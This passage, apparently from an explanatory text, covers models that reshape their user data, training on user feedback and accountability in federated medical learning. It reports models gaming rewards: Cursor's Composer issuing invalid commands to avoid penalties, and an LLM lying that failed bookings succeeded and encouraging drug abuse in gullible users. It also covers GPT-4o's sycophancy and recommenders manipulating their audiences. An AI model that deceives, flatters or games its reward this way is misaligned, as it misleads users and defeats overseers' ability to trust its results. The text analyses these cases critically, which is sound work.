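A model also changes its data by driving people away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume that the number of users in group k changes from one round to the next by

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) is the share of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The higher a group's loss, the more of its members leave and the less the group counts when the operator retrains.

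Suppose a keyboard has a single setting. Group A prefers −1, group B prefers 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their preference. Retraining sets the keyboard to the average preference of its current users. Under one of Hashimoto and colleagues' retention rules, a share e^(−R) of each group stays each round, where R is the group's average loss. Suppose also that 1,000 new users join each group per round.

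| | Users in A | Users in B | Setting | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,800 | 1,200 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| After 5 updates | 2,266 | 1,260 | −0.29 | 0.51 | 1.65 | 0.92 |
| After 10 updates | 2,891 | 1,170 | −0.42 | 0.33 | 2.03 | 0.82 |

Group B's loss has risen by 41 percent, and its share of users has dropped from 40 to 29 percent, even though as many of its members join as before. The result still looks like success to the operator, because the keyboard has gained a third more users and the average loss has fallen by 15 percent. Starting with groups of equal size offers little protection, because a small chance difference between them grows by about 10 percent per round. The fair setting is even less stable with absolute instead of squared error, because training then follows the median, which moves to the larger group's preference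 as soon as the groups differ in size at all.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with equal group sizes and similar accuracy for both groups. In the run they illustrate, one group had almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds. Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst average loss over a range of reweightings of the users. In practice, training ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it. This therefore protects a badly served minority without anyone identifying its members, and in the simulation it kept the minority's accuracy at about 80 percent.

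They then tested text completion with 1,000 online workers, who copied tweets in African-American or standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. They put the answers into the retention formula and estimated that the robust method would raise retention in the African-American English group from 0.70 to 0.85. The study didn't follow actual users over time, and workers were assigned tweets regardless of the dialect they spoke, so it supports the mechanism more than the size of the effect. Hashimoto and colleagues also concede that their method is vulnerable to attackers in the same way as the fair objectives for federations.

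*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender system with a popular and a niche class of users, who visit more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones. If the two classes are hard to tell apart, the niche class leaves entirely once the popular class exceeds a threshold share of the population. The threshold was 35 percent in the main simulation, so niche users left when the popular class made up 50 percent of the population and stayed when it made up 25 percent. The threshold also moves as visiting habits change. In one run it fell from 53 to 49 percent, so both classes visited more often at first, and the niche class began to leave only later. An operator who checked only the early trend would have wrongly predicted that both classes would stay.

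The paper includes logs of about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche items stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. This fits the model, but niche listeners may leave for other reasons, such as a small catalogue in their genre. The paper's result on the longer-run loss of niche users comes from a simulation fitted to the logs.

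Equalising users' treatment helps retain them only if the operator equalises what makes people stay. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that someone may abandon a speech-based login because it makes errors, whereas a loan applicant leaves after a rejection, even a correct one. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) tested services that match users with each other. Maximising the number of matches produced far more of them than matching users uniformly, but retained almost the same share of users. A fairness rule also did poorly, because it ignored how many matches each user needed to be satisfied.

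There is some evidence that better treatment sustains participation. In Norway's iFlex experiment, which paid households to use less electricity at certain times, those that had recently responded more also made larger reductions later. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) uses this pattern to argue that spreading such requests fairly can benefit the company making them. But households that were already keen would respond more both times, so the pattern alone doesn't show that being asked made them keener.

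When the data shift, operators also need to know whether users changed their views or left. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that 70.5 percent of users in Reddit discussions of Brexit appeared in only one of the periods it compared, and it attributes the apparent polarisation to who stayed rather than to changes of mind. A model retrained on such data would follow a shift in opinion that few individuals had experienced. To separate the two effects, an operator has to track the same users across versions.

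Removing a user doesn't necessarily remove that user's influence, which may depend on how attentive the remaining users are. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulated a robot that learned from several users' corrections and then lost one of those users. In the version where users corrected the robot only partially, the habit it had learned from the departed user disappeared within two rounds if the others noticed every violation of their own preferences. When they noticed only 40 percent, a small part of the habit remained after four rounds.

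### Incentives to change the users

Driving group B away was a side effect in the keyboard example, but training can also favour models that have such effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, note that a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing its audience until clicks are easier to predict. The incentive to change the audience is "hidden" if the training method never responds to it, and changing the method can reveal it even if the loss stays the same.

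Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test. A program must predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero in the next step. If the numbers have a variance of 1, this raises the expected squared error by a little over 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 in the next step. Ordinary gradient descent minimizes only the current error, and programs trained with it learned to predict 0. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. With large populations, the selected programs often predicted more than 0.5. Copies that had manipulated their data had lower errors by the time of selection, so their parameters spread.

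In a simulated news service, population-based training likewise raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. This happened only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating programs among copies of the environment, so that one program's manipulation would benefit the next program instead. Rotation worked in the minimal tests but not in the news service.

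An operator who keeps whichever version scores best with live users is making a similar selection by hand. Each version's loss may depend only on the next click, but if the versions have had weeks to change their audiences, the comparison will favour the one whose changes raised its score most. The operator's choice among trained models therefore becomes part of the effective objective.

Users can also change a language model's objective when later versions are trained on the outputs they choose to keep. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on the successful answers of its earlier versions, and its performance on planning tasks more than doubled within five generations. The paper proves that such filtering is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the answers kept and 0 for the rest. If users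 do the filtering by sharing some answers and discarding others, their choices act as a reward that developers did not specify and that may conflict with the model's safety training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could happen when feedback is easy to exploit. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. As a booking assistant, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the users could not see the error and gave bad news a thumbs-down. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug abuse or violence in gullible users who rewarded such answers, even when they made up only 2 percent of all users, while it continued to behave properly with the others.

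If two percent of users are gullible, misbehaviour towards all of them would raise the overall rate by only two percentage points, so an average could easily hide it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harm. The experiment provides little evidence of how often real users give feedback that rewards manipulation, because the researchers used other language models as the users and designed their weaknesses.

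### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By spring 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, since its launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including signals for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update deliberately changed the reward by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

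A reasonable signal can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing rewards score a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Above a weight of 0.5, training favours flattery, even though the existing rewards favour the frank answer as much as before. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, in which it believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

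Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares how two groups of users respond to different versions, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it required before launch measured it.

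The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had trained the model to earn such ratings, so good results could have come from better answers or from more flattery. The testers' impressions were vaguer but did not depend on the reward, so there was good reason to investigate them before launch.

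OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It started the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, and the full rollback took about 24 hours.

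In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. On 2 May it published the fuller account, which it called an early assessment, and announced several reforms:

- to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when the A/B results are good;
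- to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add a test for sycophancy;
- to improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, including checks against the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave;
- to let volunteers try some updates before general release;
- to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the stated objective had not changed when the coded reward did. It is less clear how much the new signal from thumbs-up ratings contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI did not publish the signal's weight or compare the update with an otherwise identical version without it, and it said memory may also have contributed in some cases.

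### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

Meta ran the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot answers would receive a "Love" (heart) reaction. They then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight given to this reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and each version received at least a million prompts in a live test. All figures come from Meta itself.

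| Weight of "Love" reward | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the models learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on the new reward asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, even when the user had typed gibberish.

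Han and colleagues had good reason to trust their reward model, because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of "Love" reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had trained directly on the scores. A measure that predicts users' reactions well among ordinary models can become misleading about quality once training targets it. In this case, the live rate of "Love" reactions did rise, as the reward model predicted, but those reactions became a weaker sign of a useful answer.

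The lower weight seems a sensible compromise, though the evidence that it helps is weak. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is roughly 1 to 19 percent. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, but one enthusiastic user may have sent many of them.

### Live reinforcement learning at Cursor

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, has shortened the cycle from months to hours. It first used live feedback for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, showing it earns on average

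0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make suggestions only when p exceeds 25 percent. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, it would do so from 10 percent and interrupt people more often. The rewards thus contain a judgement about how many bad suggestions a good one is worth.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next step. It reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the gain was almost entirely a reduction in unwanted suggestions.

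In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, convert their responses into rewards and adjust the model's parameters. They then run tests and release the new checkpoint if it shows no significant decline.

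The speed has a technical purpose. Reinforcement learning works best when the data come from the same model that the program is adjusting, and old data increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Cursor reports these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
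| Response time | −10.3% |

The company reports these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because the programmer usually has to work with it, although people also keep code they haven't read.

Composer learned at least two ways to game its reward. Cursor originally discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Suppose that the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and that the model has a 20 percent chance of success. A real attempt receives −0.6 on average and an invalid command receives 0, so the invalid command is the better choice. Cursor responded by counting invalid commands as negative examples. In this illustration, they would then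 receive −1, and the real attempt would be the better choice.

The discarding rule changed the effective objective in the same way as a security filter that discards a hospital's updates, though it probably looked like routine data cleaning. The important difference is that Composer's training produced more and more of the examples that the rule excluded, whereas the hospital's patients don't change in response to the filter.

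The other trick was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, and Cursor wanted the model to ask some. But the reward had nothing to discourage it from asking too many, and without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. It has not published the new formula, so outsiders can't tell how the reward now balances questions and edits.

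Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users want to get things done and will complain. Each attempt at gaming then serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is correct but doesn't help much, since both tricks arose from a reward that did not capture what users wanted.

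Their argument about complaints is stronger for programming than for conversation. A programmer soon notices that a command failed, whereas OpenAI's test users liked the flattering model. Even in programming, the argument applies only to faults that appear quickly. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone discovers a security flaw in that edit three months later, the model will already have been rewarded for the edit, and at full speed Cursor would have released more than 400 further checkpoints.

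## Who is accountable when nobody decided on the change

Nobody at Cursor decided that Composer should learn to issue invalid commands. When a change like this harms someone, there may be no decision to criticise, but the person harmed can still ask for an explanation. They may not be owed one, but people can settle in advance who owes such explanations and to whom.

### What accountability requires

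*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the government of the European Union, but the definition also fits a federation of hospitals. The coordinator is the actor, and a board of member hospitals can be the forum. The board can ask why the coordinator discarded hospital 3's updates, decide whether the reasons were good, and replace the coordinator if they were not.

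Courts, auditors and journalists can serve as the forum, as can the actor's employer. A forum doesn't need the power to punish. Bovens notes that ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but can still be very effective at securing redress, and that audit offices expose waste but usually leave it to parliament to act. But he insists that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. He also separates accountability from consultation. If the hospitals ask patients which errors matter most before choosing a loss, the patients take part in the decision, but nobody has yet been held to account for it.

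Bovens's definition of accountability allows obligations that actors impose on themselves and counts bad publicity as a consequence, so even a press conference can qualify. OpenAI's public explanation of the GPT-4o update is a borderline case by this standard, because critics could damage the company's reputation but could not compel it to answer further questions. Publicity is a weak basis for accountability when outsiders seldom notice that a model has changed.

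People often confuse four other ideas with accountability. For each one, the table gives a case from the fracture-prediction federation where it applies without the others.

| Idea | Meaning | A case in which it occurs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | An actor must answer to a forum | The coordinator has to explain a drop in accuracy to the board at a closed meeting. It took every reasonable precaution, nobody has a legal claim and the logs don't reveal the cause, but the board may still replace it. |
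| Moral responsibility | Someone deserves blame or praise | An engineer sees that the filter is discarding hospital 3's updates, says nothing and deletes the log. Nobody finds out, and no patient suffers an injury that the law would compensate. |
| Legal liability | Someone must compensate the victim | The law makes the vendor pay for injuries from its product even without fault. Its insurer settles a claim confidentially, and nobody establishes which update caused the injury. |
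| Transparency | Outsiders can see how the system works | The coordinator publishes its aggregation rule and weights. Nothing has gone wrong, and nobody has a right to question the choice. |
| Traceability | Records link an outcome to its cause | A sealed log would show that a power cut at hospital 2 spoiled an update. Nobody was at fault, and nobody has a duty to open the log. |

### The responsibility gap

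Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Normally, he says, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer for one that does not. If you burn down your house while using an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. This division works because a specification lets the operator predict what the machine will do. Matthias thinks it fails for machines that change their own rules during use. His argument has four steps:

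1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes its rules while it operates, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. Nobody else has that control either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what the machine does in that situation.

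One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer points out that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery and that nobody could have predicted this wait.

The first step is plausible only if control at some earlier time can be enough for accountability. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we blame her if she set out knowing that she was exhausted, even if she didn't foresee where she would crash.

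The second step is true of particular outcomes but often false of kinds of outcome. Matthias says the manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's algorithm eventually minimises overall waiting time. Suppose a new routine saves 100 passengers 20 seconds each but makes one executive wait an extra 30 minutes. Total waiting falls by 200 seconds, so an algorithm with this objective adopts the routine. The manufacturer could not have known who would be left waiting, but it could have known that the objective somebody chose for the lift permits very long waits for a few people, and it could have set a maximum wait.

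This suggests a general reply to the third step, which is that someone chose to run an automatic update process and also chose its schedule, its tests and the means of stopping it. Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

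His remark about alternatives leads to the best reply. Suppose that the fracture model would become outdated without retraining, and that the coordinator tested every update at every hospital and could restore the previous version within an hour. An update still harms a patient in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. We can't blame the coordinator for running the updates, because it was right to do so, and nobody made any other choice that we could blame them for.

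The rejoinder succeeds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Matthias's. It covers only harms that occur despite adequate precautions, and someone has to show that the precautions were adequate. Learning machines may make such harms more frequent, but they also occur without learning machines. Matthias himself describes a technician who remotely steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

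More importantly, the gap concerns blame, and accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't depend on blame, because a federation can assign the duty to explain before anyone knows whether there will be a fault. The coordinator in the example still has to show the board what it tested and why it released the update. If its account is convincing, the board may conclude that nobody deserves blame, but only after hearing the account.

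The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as arguing that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version is more plausible than the claim that responsibility disappears altogether. But if responsibility falls with control, operators have a reason to give up control, so a forum should also ask why they gave it up.

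### Many hands

A different problem arises when someone is at fault but nobody can tell who. Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper that she co-wrote, apply it to machine learning. They restate the four levels at which it can arise:

- An organisation produces software without any one person being responsible for all the decisions.
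- Several groups of engineers write different parts and often reuse parts from outside.
- The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable.
- A fault may lie in the code, the hardware or the connection between them.

In a federation, even more people and tools shape the model, because every hospital has its own staff, programs and scanners. The model may also start from a pretrained one, which many people built. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers design pretrained models for general purposes, while users apply them to specific ones. If the developers failed to say what the model was suitable for, they may be partly to blame for a resulting harm.

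Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet. Better records can uncover a hidden fault, but they don't help with the gap Matthias describes, where nobody committed one. A federation that can't explain a failure should therefore improve its records before concluding that nobody was responsible.

Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability. Developers may treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", people may blame the computer, and companies may claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. Statistical models make it easier to treat errors as unavoidable and to blame the computer. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, engineers find that a tumour detector is 94 percent accurate, as they had promised. They can then dismiss each error as part of the expected 6 percent, although people chose the model and accepted that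 error rate.

In a federation, the 94 percent may be an average of 97 percent at hospitals 1 and 2, which hold nine tenths of the records, and 67 percent at hospital 3. The coordinator could still truthfully report that the model performs as promised.

Cooper and colleagues recommend audits at each stage of development and clearer standards for reusing models. They also favour strict liability, under which whoever is best placed to prevent a harm must compensate the victim even if nobody proves fault. At present, they argue, victims bear losses that look like bad luck. Strict liability would shift those losses to a party that can reduce the risk.

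Strict liability is a good answer to the problem of compensation, but in a federation it could lead to exclusion. A coordinator that had to pay for every injury would have a reason to exclude hospital 3, whose unusual patients get the worst predictions. Nobody would learn from the payment what went wrong, either. Strict liability would work better with a duty to explain and a rule against excluding a hospital merely because the model performs badly for it.

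### A worse model at one hospital

Suppose that hospital 3 replaces its scanner. The hospital's updates now look unusual, so the coordinator's filter discards them, and the model stops learning from its patients. The model's miss rate, the share of fractures it fails to predict, rises from 10 to 25 percent at hospital 3 and falls from 10 to 8 percent at the other two hospitals. If hospital 3 has a tenth of all fractures, the overall miss rate falls from 10 to 9.7 percent, even though the model has become worse for hospital 3 without anyone deciding that it should.

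| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | That the filter kept discarding hospital 3's updates, but not why | The filter, the release of new versions, and whether a hospital hears about rejected updates |
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | That their own results had improved; about hospital 3, only what the coordinator reported | Their votes on the filter and on separate tests for each hospital |
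| Vendor of the training software | That such filters can reject honest but unusual clients, as Sun and colleagues found in experiments | The default settings, the warnings in the manual and an automatic alert |
| Clinic at hospital 3 | That it had a new scanner and, after some months, that the model was missing more fractures | Its own reliance on the model, and whether it reported the scanner and the missed fractures |

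The clinic would have needed time to notice. If it sees 12 fractures a month, the higher miss rate means about three missed fractures a month instead of one. Under the old rate, three or more would occur by chance in about 11 percent of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a change. After three months, the clinic would have about nine missed fractures, and the chance of at least that many under the old rate is below 1 percent. By then, a federation that retrains monthly would have released three new versions.

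The clinic knew about the scanner and the coordinator knew about the rejected updates. Neither fact seemed alarming alone, but together they would have explained the problem. The failure was less a lack of knowledge than the lack of a duty to share it. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) makes the related suggestion that hospitals may need to tell developers when they change their equipment.

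The coordinator is the most accountable party in this example. It could see the rejections and stop a release, and sending a message to hospital 3 would have taken almost no effort. If secure aggregation had hidden the individual updates, the coordinator could not have seen the rejections, but it would then have to explain why it released new versions without test results from each hospital.

The other parties have narrower questions to answer. The clinic must explain why it didn't report the scanner, and the vendor must explain its default settings. If the vendor's manual clearly warned about unusual hospitals, more of the responsibility passes to the coordinator, much as a specification passes responsibility from manufacturer to operator in Matthias's account. Hospitals 1 and 2 did nothing to cause the drop, but if they voted for a filter without asking for results from each site, they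 must explain why.

### Opacity from federation

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues trace part of this problem to what they call "federation opacity". Each hospital can inspect its own data, but nobody, including the developers, can inspect all the data that trained the model. Deep learning already has "inference opacity", meaning users can't tell why a model gives a particular output for particular inputs. A federated medical model usually has both, a combination they call a "double black box".

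They give the example of a hospital that contributes poor data. The model learns a false association from the data, which leads doctors to treat several patients wrongly. If the coordinator can't trace the error, the federation may be unable to hold that hospital responsible or deter others from the same carelessness. It may even have to withdraw the model from every site and redesign it.

Federated learning also blocks methods that explain a prediction by finding the training examples behind it. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues consider this conflict unavoidable, because federated learning is meant to stop outsiders from inferring anything about the training data. Developers can still study how a model responds to its inputs.

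Some of their claims are too strong, such as that studies of federated medical models cannot provide any information about the training data. Hospitals can publish how many patients they have in each age group, which scanners they use and how common each diagnosis is without releasing individual records. Such summaries would have revealed hospital 3's new scanner, but not wrong labels.

Even when training data are pooled, a hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't inspect them. But the vendor can, so a regulator or court can demand answers from one party. In a federation, each hospital can answer only for its own share of the data.

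That difference makes accountability harder but not impossible. The members can agree that each hospital answers for its own data and lets an independent auditor check a sample of its labels on site. The coordinator can answer for how it tests and combines updates. None of this requires one person to see all the data, although everyone could still miss an error that arises only when several hospitals' data are combined.

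### Opacity from updating

Retraining also creates what Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls "update opacity", where experts can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. A doctor at hospital 3 might enter the same values for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receive a high risk for the first and a low risk for the second. The newer answer may be worse, because an update that improves overall accuracy can still make the model less accurate in particular cases.

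Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models until the users adapted. He infers that the adjustment takes longer when users don't understand what has changed. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

Developers can measure one part of the disruption with a compatibility score. This is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose that the old version is right about 90 of 100 patients and the new one about 93:

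- Among the 90 patients whom the old version got right, the new version is right about 84.
- Among the other 10, the new version is right about 9.

The new version is three points more accurate, but its compatibility score is only 84/90, or 93 percent. It has introduced six errors in cases where doctors may have learned to trust the model. Developers can raise the score by favouring continuity when they train the new version, but this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy. They also need to know the right answers, and Hatherley points out that medicine has no agreed definition or test for some conditions, such as sepsis.

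One objection is that people also change their minds without explaining why. A specialist may give different advice this year from last year, and doctors follow revised guidelines whose reasons they don't know. Hatherley replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. In the covid pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful. But he thinks models deserve more concern because a specialist can answer questions, minor updates can change a model's answers dramatically, a model can affect millions of decisions at once, and users tend to rely too heavily on automated advice.

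The reply about scale is strong. The reply that specialists can answer questions is weaker as Hatherley states it, because a specialist's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact. He makes the same complaint about programs that try to explain a model's outputs. A better reason to care about answers is that a specialist can face consequences for giving bad ones. Because a model can't face consequences, a person or organisation has to answer for it.

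Hatherley considers several remedies and finds none sufficient:

- Programs that explain why two versions differ would address the problem directly, but they would only approximate the models' reasoning and could make users overconfident.
- "Update cards", short notices of what has changed, could list new error rates and shifts in the training data. They would describe the model in general without explaining a particular output, and they would be impractical if updates came every other day. Cursor's five-hour cycle would be far too fast for them.
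- Testing each new version is essential, but better results for the model alone don't guarantee better decisions by the doctors who use it.

Hatherley concludes that when the stakes are high, models simple enough for users to understand may often be the best choice, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Whether that is right depends on how much accuracy is lost, which varies from task to task, as he recognises.

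Update opacity is a more serious obstacle for a doctor than for a board that reviews a release, because the doctor has to decide whether to believe the old version or the new one about a particular patient. The board can judge whether the coordinator tested the new version at each hospital, warned the clinics and kept the old version available, even if no one can explain why the two versions disagree about that patient.

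### Who runs the coordinator

The coordinator controls the aggregation rule, the schedule of updates and much of the security. In a federation of separate organisations, it must also hold members to agreed rules, settle disputes and keep the project solvent. In *The governance of federated learning*, Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025) consulted 15 experts from health care, finance and energy and described five ways to organise the coordinator's role. The four mature projects they examined used only two of the five. Three medical projects are consortia, and Google runs Gboard in-house.

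They use the term "locus of accountability" for the party that makes the decisions. This identifies the actor in Bovens's definition, but not the forum. The table therefore adds the forum that each kind of coordinator would most naturally answer to, along with a weakness of the arrangement.

| Form | Who runs the coordinator | To whom it would mainly answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Independent organisations that share ownership of the model | The members, under their agreement | The members judge a body that they run themselves |
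| In-house | One company | Its managers, and regulators and courts from outside | Users have no direct part in the forum |
| Joint venture | A new company that the members set up, usually to sell the model | Its owners | The owners profit from the model and may play down its faults |
| Third party | A university, non-profit or public authority | The members or the body that appointed it | It may know too little about local conditions |
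| Decentralised autonomous organisation | Participants, through rules that run as software | The participants, by vote | Perhaps no person has a duty to explain |

Barbereau and colleagues suggest that a financial regulator could oversee the training of a fraud detector for several banks, because the regulator has no commercial interest in the model. Its oversight would reduce the risk that one bank manipulates the result. But if the regulator also ran the coordinator, it would be a poor judge of complaints about the training, so the banks and their customers would need another forum for those complaints.

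To find out who is accountable for a change, one has to read the agreement and see who can inspect the logs, stop an update or dismiss the coordinator, because the name of an arrangement doesn't show how it works. For example, Barbereau and colleagues classify a brain tumour project with data from 71 sites on six continents as a consortium, but they also cite it when they suggest that a single trusted institution could act as a third party.

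A federation can also let its members exchange updates directly, without a coordinator. Barbereau and colleagues say that this avoids a single point of failure and can improve fairness between members. But it also removes the most obvious actor to hold accountable, so the members would have to appoint someone to answer for the shared rules.

Whoever starts a federation usually controls how it works, according to Barbereau and colleagues. They also note that each additional member tends to improve the model less, so early members may argue that later ones deserve a smaller reward. If hospital 3 joins late and its data do little to help the other hospitals, it will be in a weak position to demand changes, even if its patients depend heavily on the model. An agreement could protect it by giving every hospital, however much data it contributes, the right to see its own results and to require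 an explanation when they get worse.

The patients don't automatically belong to the forum in any of the five forms. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed through blameworthy conduct should almost always have a place in it. Barbereau and colleagues provide a list, which they describe as non-exhaustive, of questions for a new federation to settle, such as who stores the model and who may use it. The list doesn't include who may demand an explanation. A consortium could give a patients' representative access to the results for each hospital and the right to a written answer from the coordinator.

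## Tracing a change when individual updates are private

A coordinator can explain to a hospital why the shared model got worse only if it knows what each member sent. Under secure aggregation, it sees only the sum of the updates. Federations have good reason to hide individual updates, since a dishonest operator could inspect them and learn a great deal about the people whose data produced them (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, *Confidential Federated Computations*, 2024).

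### Masks that cancel

Suppose the three hospitals' updates for one parameter are 2, 3 and 7. Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Hospitals 1 and 2 agree on 5, hospitals 1 and 3 on −4, and hospitals 2 and 3 on 1.

| | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 2 | +5 − 4 | 3 |
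| Hospital 2 | 3 | −5 + 1 | −1 |
| Hospital 3 | 7 | +4 − 1 | 10 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

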